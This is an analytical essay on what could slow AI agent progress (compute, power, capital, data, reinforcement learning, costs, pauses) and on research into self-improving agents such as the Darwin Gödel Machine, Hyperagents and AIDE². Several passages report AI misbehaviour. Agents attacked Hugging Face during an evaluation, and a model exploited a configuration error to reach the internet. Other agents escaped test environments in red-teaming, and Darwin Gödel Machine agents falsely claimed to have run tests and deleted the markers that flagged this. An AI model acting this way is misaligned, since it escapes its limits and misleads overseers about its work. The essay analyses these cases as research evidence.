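Companies could look for such a stall by giving each new model the same set of real tasks, including ambiguous ones. Success rates on everyday work cannot replace this test, because the tasks change along with the models. Separate results for each kind of work would also help, because the average can keep rising for a while after progress on a necessary part of AI development has stopped. For example, agents might come close to 100% on monitoring training runs but still complete only about a quarter of the serving code after several more generations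 of models.

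## What could stop or slow the progress of agents?

Agents have improved while developers used more computing power, data and money every year, and none of these can keep growing at the present rate. A shortage of any one of them could stop progress or only slow it, depending on how much of the progress comes from that input.

### How much would slower compute growth matter?

Compute is the arithmetic that chips carry out, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better training methods also let developers get more out of each operation, a gain called algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

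Suppose that compute growth falls to 1.5 times a year and efficiency still triples. Effective compute then grows 4.5-fold. Benchmark scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time developers multiply compute by the same factor, so the logarithms give the fairer comparison:

ln 4.5 / ln 15 = 1.50 / 2.71 ≈ 0.56

The logarithmic growth rate drops by about 44%, so effective compute doubles every five and a half months instead of every three. The table shows what this could mean for the Epoch Capabilities Index if the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute and 15-fold annual growth in compute produces the recent gain of 15 points a year.

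| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 15 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 8 |
| None | 3× | 3× | 6 |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.25× | 4.5 |
| None | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1 |

Gaining eight points a year is a slowdown. A plateau, meaning a gain of a point or less a year, would require compute to stop growing and algorithmic progress to almost stop.

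The second and third rows assume that algorithmic progress doesn't need growing compute. It probably does to some extent, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* warns that companies with less compute would run fewer or smaller experiments and find fewer improvements. The fourth row allows for this by slowing both inputs, which reduces the growth rate by 70% but doesn't produce a plateau.

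### Chips and data centres

The leading companies have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. With better chips as well, its compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

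At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the AI compute in operation. If two companies start with 20% and grow a third faster than everyone else, they have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

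Adding compute also takes longer as projects get bigger. A company can rent a thousand chips within days. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a chip factory takes four to five. Investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once, so they wait for returns on each stage before paying for the next. Epoch's best guess in September 2025 was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to this wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

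These times can shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. Spending also hadn't slowed a year after the forecast. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. The forecast could still be right, because the longest delays apply to clusters much larger than any that exist. A shortage of chip factories is already plausible. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more.

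Growth in training compute could slow sooner than growth in the total stock of compute, because part of it has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and projects that they will reach nine months around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). A developer planning a run longer than that would probably do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Companies could compensate by training on more chips at once, but those chips have to come from the same supply.

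### Electric power

A training run needs many chips working closely together, so power matters most at individual sites. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an April 2025 projection by Epoch that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Epoch thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site uses close to that much power.

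The total power supply looks less restrictive than the supply at any single site. Epoch AI considers more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity plausible worldwide by 2030, with more than 50 in the United States, where it would approach 5% of all generating capacity. If no single site can get 9 gigawatts, a company could split a training run among several sites, though communication between them would add some overhead.

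In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined power, chips, data and communication delays together and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. This is 400 times the compute of Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025 and which Epoch has listed as the largest known run. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach that size in early 2029. These limits therefore leave room for about two more years of growth at the recent rate, if there is enough funding.

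### Capital and revenue

Epoch estimates that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. Once the leading companies have taken most of the available chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require this spending to more than double every year, even though a dollar buys more computing power over time. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of current world output. Epoch thinks this could happen only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

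There are earlier signs of financial strain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend on savings, loans or outside investors. AI developers have relied on investors all along. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI.

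Revenue has grown fast enough to keep investors interested. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in a single quarter. An Epoch case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. A lack of capital is therefore more likely to slow progress between 2027 and 2030 than right away, and the timing depends largely on whether customers keep buying.

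Even if investors stopped raising their spending, compute would keep growing, because companies would still buy new chips every year and keep most of the old ones. Chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a constant training budget would buy about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. This is close to the 1.5 in the worked example, so the example is a fair picture of a funding freeze.

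### Human-written data

Larger models need more text, and the web contains a limited amount. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of weights a model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A widely used rule sets D at 20 tokens per weight, but many newer models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, and these need more. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on these limits, suggests 240 tokens for each weight in use. Then

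C = 6 × N × 240N = 1,440N²

A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the essay treats as possible in 2026, would use about 1.7 trillion weights per token and 400 trillion training tokens. Under the older rule, the same run would have needed only about 115 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including the spam and duplicates that developers filter out.

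Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, which would bring Common Crawl to the equivalent of 1,200 trillion tokens, three times what that run needs. Because data needs grow with the square root of compute, three times the data is enough for nine times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach that level in about 16 months, so developers would run out of data around 2028, or sooner if much of the text is too low in quality to use.

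Other data could postpone the date. The whole indexed web has about 500 trillion words, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, and images, video and audio might triple the data available for training, which would add another 16 months by the same calculation. Silver and Sutton propose that agents generate their own data by acting, which has no such limit. The resources this requires depend on how much a model learns from each attempt.

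### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that models learn very little from each attempt at a long task. In pretraining, models learn from every token of text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token. Reinforcement learning often gives only a pass or a fail, and the model may generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets that result, or a million if the task would take a person more than an hour. Ord estimates that the information available per unit of compute on such long tasks is around a millionth of that in pretraining.

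A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the chance of success is p, it carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 at 50% but only 0.08 at 99%. Making an agent highly reliable at a task it can already do therefore gives less information per attempt than teaching it a harder one.

Ord names several weaknesses in his own argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less. A scorer can give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. One bit about whether a program works may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a careless web forum comment. And a constant disadvantage, however large, would make reinforcement learning expensive without making its returns diminish. But the disadvantage grows as tasks get longer, because an attempt that is ten times as long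 still ends in a single pass or fail and so yields a tenth of the information per token.

He suspects that agents will improve at a narrower range of skills as a result. Pretraining covers everything people write about, so it improves skills nobody targeted, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves what developers choose to train. In METR's November results, agents made rapid gains on checkable tasks but produced useless designs for new evaluations. This fits his suspicion, although one round of tests can't establish the cause.

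Ord's other argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, concerns how much compute reinforcement learning needs. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because this gain is about half as large, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more compute. By a similar conversion, Ord estimates that a gain as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more compute for reinforcement learning.

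Developers could accept poor returns from reinforcement learning while it used little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. They can't do so again, because another millionfold increase would make training cost about a million times as much.

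In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain but doubts that climbing from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study at much smaller scales, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If developers achieved the same on large models, the climb would take about 100 times more compute. Epoch adds that OpenAI had little reason to make this stage of training efficient while it was cheap.

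Ord expected "a bit of slowdown this year" in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026). He thought developers could still multiply reinforcement learning compute by ten before it matched pretraining, and by ten again after that. By his rule, those two steps together would produce another rise from about 33% to 66% on a suitable test. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no clear slowdown by September. This slightly favours Epoch's reading, but Ord's argument places the serious slowdown after both steps.

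### The cost of running agents

If progress comes from longer reasoning, that reasoning adds to the cost of every run. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work, dividing the cost of an attempt at a task by the time a person would need. He puts GPT-5 at about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, the same hourly cost as a software engineer. OpenAI's earlier model o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its limit.

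The comparison is worse for agents once failures are counted, because an agent at its 50% horizon fails half the time. At $120 an hour, a two-hour attempt by GPT-5 costs $240, so each success costs $480 on average, twice the price of the engineer. Ord concludes that METR's trend partly reflects rising spending and that practical use will lag increasingly behind it. He also warns that the chart covered few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, so the real costs of those models could be several times lower.

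Epoch replies that the price of any fixed level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath's problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to do the same, at about a third of the total cost. If prices fall five to ten times a year, an agent that costs $350 an hour would cost between $35 and $70 a year later. Todd put the price of a one-hour coding task in Claude Code at about 30 cents by spring 2026, compared with $30 for a person.

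Epoch acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models responsible for these price falls, and that a model below a certain size may never be a good general agent. Even so, a new ability that is too expensive for ordinary use at first may be affordable a year or two later. High running costs delay the use of agents more than they limit what the best agents can do.

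A shortage of chips could also slow the progress of agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. A shortage would affect agents first because they work with long texts, which take far more memory and computation per token. Epoch estimated that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, running the large open model Kimi K2.6, could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000. Its rough estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

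Todd notes that the price of renting compute, which normally falls by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even at record spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That growth rate can't last long, because it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

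More efficient software has eased the shortage somewhat. By November 2026, Epoch found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, although the chips' raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. If demand still grows tenfold a year, it will more than double relative to supply annually. Some users will then have to switch to smaller models, and developers will have to choose between serving customers and training the next model.

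### Deliberate limits

Companies can also choose to slow down, and two did in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. That same month, Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

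This second pause lasted only 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access. Together, OpenAI's two pauses took up about 25 days of a single quarter. At that rate, the company would lose about 25% of its progress from the affected training unless it could make up the time. More capable agents may cause more such incidents, so repeated pauses could realistically slow progress.

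Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a broader slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Coordination matters because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who do not limit how fast a company trains. OpenAI's Sam Altman did the same when he endorsed the essay.

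The United States government has resisted any such limit. President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside audits but does not cap training. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, while the pauses and calls for restraint were in the news.

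## Can agents improve their own code and training?

If compute, data and money grow more slowly, developers will have to get more out of what they already have, and agents could do part of that work by improving themselves. In published experiments, agents have rewritten their own harnesses and scored higher afterwards, and models have improved by training on data they produced. Recursive self-improvement also requires a system to become better at producing the next improvement, and very few experiments have shown this.

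### The common loop

Most of these systems run a loop in which a model proposes a change, the software runs the changed version, and a verifier scores the result. If the score is good enough, the loop keeps the new version and starts the next round from it. Suppose a coding agent solves 40 of 100 test problems, and its logs show that it often loses its place in long files. It writes a tool that displays a file in sections, and the new version solves 46, so the loop keeps the tool. The next change lowers the score to 43, so the loop discards it and returns to the version that solved 46.

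Some systems change the harness. These changes take effect at once, and a person can read them. Others produce training data, which has no effect until a model is trained on it. A third group adjusts the weights more directly, for example by training the model on its own corrected outputs. Researchers can test a new harness by running the agent on some tasks, but to test new data or weights they must first train a model. Partly for this reason, most of the detailed experiments concern harnesses.

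### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system works as follows:

1. Start an archive with one simple coding agent, which has a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
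2. Pick a parent from the archive.
3. Have the parent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts and propose one new feature.
4. Have the parent add that feature to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
5. Test the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, then return to step 2.

The system favours parents with high scores and few working children. In a simplified version, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has three children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has none gets 0.30, so the system would pick the second three times as often. The archive also keeps children that score lower than their parents, because a feature that doesn't help at first may become useful after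 a later change.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The model's weights stayed the same, so the whole gain came from the harness. The agents had added better editing tools, ways to manage long contexts, and a step for reviewing their own work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested a version in which the original agent made every change and another without an archive, and both did worse than the full system.

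The researchers had deliberately started with a very simple agent, though, so some of the new features were ones that human engineers had already built into other agents. The Decoder reports that one run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent.

The claim that this loop is recursive assumes that an agent that becomes better at programming also becomes better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a programming task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that this assumption often fails, because an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. For example, an agent that solves 50% of the tasks may have children that average 45%, while one that solves 45% may have children that average 55%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by estimating their descendants' performance.

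The Darwin Gödel Machine also engaged in reward hacking. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run unit tests when they had not. In one experiment, the system developed markers to flag these false claims, but The Decoder reports that in some runs it removed the markers instead of fixing the behaviour. The false claims then went undetected, and the system received credit in the evaluation even though the problem remained.

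### Hyperagents

People wrote the procedure that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to turn benchmark logs into proposed changes, and the agents could not alter it. This matters little for programming but more for other tasks, because getting better at judging research papers, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing code. Adding another agent to improve the procedure would not solve the problem, because that agent would need improving too.

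*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and several universities, describes a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself. The system keeps the archive and fixed language model used in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large a gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

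They also tested two tasks outside ordinary programming. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores from five runs of each method.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
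| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer rather than from getting better at reviewing. Hyperagents also did not significantly outperform versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each job. The experiment therefore shows that a system can replace some human work on its improvement procedure, but not that it does that work better than people.

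Some of the changes were sensible engineering. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* describes a performance tracker and a memory of earlier versions, with notes that one was accurate but too harsh and another was more balanced. When 94% of the reviews came out as "accept", the system detected and corrected the imbalance. The robot task was to walk forward in training and to raise the body as high as possible in the test. The best agents wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the version adapted by hand often only made it stand tall.

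The most direct evidence of recursion comes from testing meta agents on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent had 50 attempts to improve a task agent, and its median gain was zero. Meta agents from the earlier paper-review and robot runs achieved a gain of 0.630. Here, too, the starting agent failed because of its output format, so part of the gain came from fixing that fault. But the original meta agent had the same chance to fix it and usually didn't.

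Other parts of the process remained fixed. In a side experiment, the system could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rules it wrote beat random choice but did not beat the rule people had designed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the loop to an agent whose job is closer to AI research. Their system, AIDE², has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, an agent repeatedly edits a program, such as one that trains a small model, to raise a score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's harness. The outer loop gives each version a the grade

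g(a) = (1/T) Σ rₜ,

where T is the number of tasks and rₜ is the score of the agent's chosen solution to task t on data it has not seen. Because each version gets the same amount of money per task, a higher grade has to come from better use of that money.

The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company, Weco AI, had developed by hand over two years.

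The original agent always worked on its best solution so far, which can leave it polishing one idea. The final version usually chooses among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, with a standard formula called UCB1:

score of strategy i = average result of i + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the number of steps so far and nᵢ is the number of those steps that used strategy i. The second term is large for strategies the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps returning to them. The final version also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks.

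One of the system's changes repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The repair was legitimate, but a system that can edit part of its own evaluation could also inflate its score.

The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on four outside benchmarks, including one in which it improved a weather-forecasting program unlike anything in its selection tasks. An intermediate version did better than the final one on two of the four. Reward hacking also became less common. In 38 test cases, agents were scored on how fast their graphics-chip code ran in isolation, and the researchers then checked whether it also sped up real training runs. Reward hacking fell from 21 cases (55%) to 12 (32%), which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

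### Training on self-produced data

Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR in 2022, a method that much later work on self-training follows. The model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and the software keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. Developers then fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and the improved model starts the next round. If it solves 300 of 1,000 questions in the first round and 400 in the second, it has more examples to learn from after the second. But the software also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and people still have to supply the questions and answers.

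SEAL, which MIT researchers published in 2025, lets a model write its own training material. The model reads a new passage and writes examples based on it, and the software trains a copy of the model on those examples. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the examples that led to better answers, so the model learns to produce more useful training data. SEAL is closer to recursion than STaR because the model improves part of its own learning process. However, each candidate set of examples requires its own training run, and repeated updates caused the model to forget earlier passages.

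R-Zero, also from 2025, starts without any human-written questions. Two copies of a model take different roles. One writes mathematics problems, and the other answers each problem several times. The most common answer becomes the label for training. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the first copy's main reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|.

The reward is highest when half of the second copy's answers to a problem agree, which keeps the problems near the limit of its ability. The models improved over the first rounds, but the majority answers became less accurate as the problems got harder. When most attempts at a problem make the same mistake, R-Zero trains the model to repeat it.

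A 2026 system for customer service takes its lessons from real failures. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a model with 31 billion weights that answers customers of a food-delivery company. A stronger model from another company inspects its conversations, finds the first wrong decision in each failed one and writes a correction. The smaller model then acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the diagnosis and the correction, the student sees only the conversation, and training reduces the difference between them:

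L = Σ pₜ(v) log(pₜ(v) / pₛ(v))

Here pₜ(v) and pₛ(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token v, and the sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. Simpler methods failed with the same small set of corrections. After training with one of them, the model handed almost every customer to a human and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases.

After five updates, CARE's rate of bad cases had fallen from 6.42% to 1.97%, below the 4.60% of GPT-5.4, the model it was replacing. That figure relies on inspections much like those that supplied the corrections, so it may miss the same errors. Accuracy rose much less, from 93.0% to 94.1%, in a simulator that checks, for example, whether a refund was really issued. Customer satisfaction, which is more independent evidence, went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 points above. CARE does improve its own weights, but an outside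 model diagnoses the problems, a person approves each release, and nothing in the results suggests that CARE gets better at improving itself.

### Model collapse and outside evidence

A model that trains only on its predecessor's output can get worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a language use a certain construction, and each model learns from 100 sentences that the previous one produced. The chance that the first sample contains no example of the construction is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that learns only the frequencies in that sample will never produce the construction, and neither will its successors. If developers keep the original sentences and add the new ones, the construction stays in the training data.

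Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue more generally, in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, that a self-improvement loop needs a criterion that does not come from the model itself. They reason that a successor that reproduces its predecessor's outputs perfectly is no better than the predecessor, and that if it reproduces them imperfectly, nothing ensures that the differences are improvements.

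They represent outside evidence as a share αₜ of the training data in round t. The part of the model's original error that remains after t rounds is then

βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁).

With 10% outside data in every round, about 12% of the error remains after 20 rounds. The error still disappears eventually if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. For example, shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the whole error, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never remove more than half of it.

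The outside evidence that Zenil and colleagues call for can come from proof checkers, programs with exact specifications, measurements or experiments rather than people, because any of these can show that the model is wrong. Their argument therefore does not rule out self-improvement by the Darwin Gödel Machine or AIDE², which run code and check the results. It applies much more directly to R-Zero, where the labels come from the model's own majority answers. One self-play experiment shows the danger of having a model judge its own outputs. The share it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

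The survey by Chen and colleagues ranks verifiers from strongest (proof checkers) to weakest (a model's opinion of its own work) and finds that self-improvement has worked best with the strong ones. But even a strong verifier misses flaws it doesn't check for, so a program can pass every test and still be poor work.

### Was the test hidden?

A rising score can be partly luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, imagine a loop in which no proposed change makes any real difference, but the scores contain random noise. The loop accepts a change whenever it sets a new record. On average it will accept

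1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

changes out of N proposals, which is about 4.2 for 99 proposals. The reported score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, although the system is no better.

AIDE² accepted seven of 99 changes, and two other full runs accepted two and four. These counts are weak evidence of improvement. If every change were useless, the number of record scores set by luck would have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so even seven would not be very surprising. This comparison is approximate, because some proposals crashed and received no grade, and real proposals are not all equally good. The outside benchmarks are much better evidence that AIDE² improved, because they played no part in choosing the changes.

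Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined studies posted up to 17 October 2026 and found 90 in which researchers call their own systems recursively self-improving. Many of the 90 did not report the experiments needed to support that claim.

| Evidence | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Tests on tasks that never influenced the choice of changes | 54 of 90 |
| Comparison with another method at the same budget | 33 of 90 |
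| Two or more complete runs, each tested outside the loop | 20 of 90 |
| Earlier and later improvement procedures compared from the same start and at the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better procedure |

The first figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding, and in a random sample that people checked, only 45% of the studies had fully separate tests. The audit also counts what researchers reported, so a missing experiment doesn't show that a system failed to improve.

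### Did the gains transfer?

Gains usually shrink outside the tasks that produced them. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another self-editing coding agent, went from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used to improve it. On two unseen benchmarks, it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points, which is still substantial but less than a third of its gain on the original tasks. A different system reached 92.8 on the tasks used to improve it but stayed within a point of its starting score on unfamiliar ones.

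Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, measured this decline. They let three systems, including hyperagents, improve while playing one of six text-based games, then tested the systems on new levels of the same difficulty, on harder levels, and on a different game that needs a similar skill. Scores rose in 16 of 18 combinations of system and game on new levels, in 14 on harder levels and in 9 on the different game. In 8 of the 18, the improved agent did worse than before on levels it had already played.

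Transfer also depended on direction. All three systems improved at Sweepmine after practising on a game called Hero, but practising on Sweepmine made all three worse at Hero. Two of the games had only five test tasks each, so individual results may be unreliable. Even so, an agent that has rewritten itself to do one job well may need retesting before anyone uses it for another.

### Would plain search do as well?

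A loop that tests 80 versions of an agent and keeps the best uses far more compute than a single run of the original. The extra attempts alone might explain the gain. A fair comparison would give the original system the same amount of compute, for example by letting it try each problem many times or having the original improver propose the same number of changes.

The papers on the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents both include the second kind of comparison, and the fixed improver did worse in both. For hyperagents, the difference was significant on both non-coding tasks. This is reasonably good evidence that rewriting the improver contributed something. But runs with the same number of proposals can differ in cost, since later agents may use longer prompts or call the model more often. AIDE²'s inner loop had a fixed monetary budget, which makes its comparison between agents cleaner, but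 that budget excludes the cost of the eight-day search.

### Did later rounds improve faster?

In published results, gains more often shrink than grow from round to round. In a system that trains models to read heart recordings, average gains on outside benchmarks fell from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Another system, which prepares training data, performed best after two rounds, and its finance score dropped from 66.1 to 58.3 after a third. AIDE² accepted its changes at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of the pace speeding up.

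An improver's gains can shrink even as it gets better, because going from 95% to 96% may be harder than going from 40% to 50%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore recommend giving an earlier and a later improver identical copies of a system and the same budget, then comparing the results.

Four studies compared an earlier improver with a later one. Three favoured the later one, including MetaRSI, in which the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. The fourth, STOP, had mixed results, as its updated improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. So a system can become better at improving itself, at least once and under some conditions. Whether such gains could sustain an acceleration depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

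Hyperagents are harder to classify. Their mathematics experiment transferred both the task agent and the meta agent, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count the experiment because either agent could have caused the gain. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November, after the audit's cut-off, reports that the meta agent accounts for nearly all of the gain.

Srikanth and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison, which they called an ignition test. They put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-designed agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The improved agent averaged a grade of 0.780, and the human-designed one averaged 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40. With so few runs, this could be chance, and they call the result inconclusive.

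### The cost of verification

Models can now propose changes very cheaply, so most of the money goes to testing which ones work. In AIDE², testing a proposal cost far more than writing it, so the team used the more capable of its two models to write the proposals. The Darwin Gödel Machine saved money by dropping agents that failed the first 10 tasks, although this can also discard a good agent that had bad luck on those tasks.

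Smaller improvements cost much more to confirm. Suppose two versions of an agent each solve about half of n separate tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(1/(2n)). For a gain of d to be twice that error, the test needs

n = 2/d²

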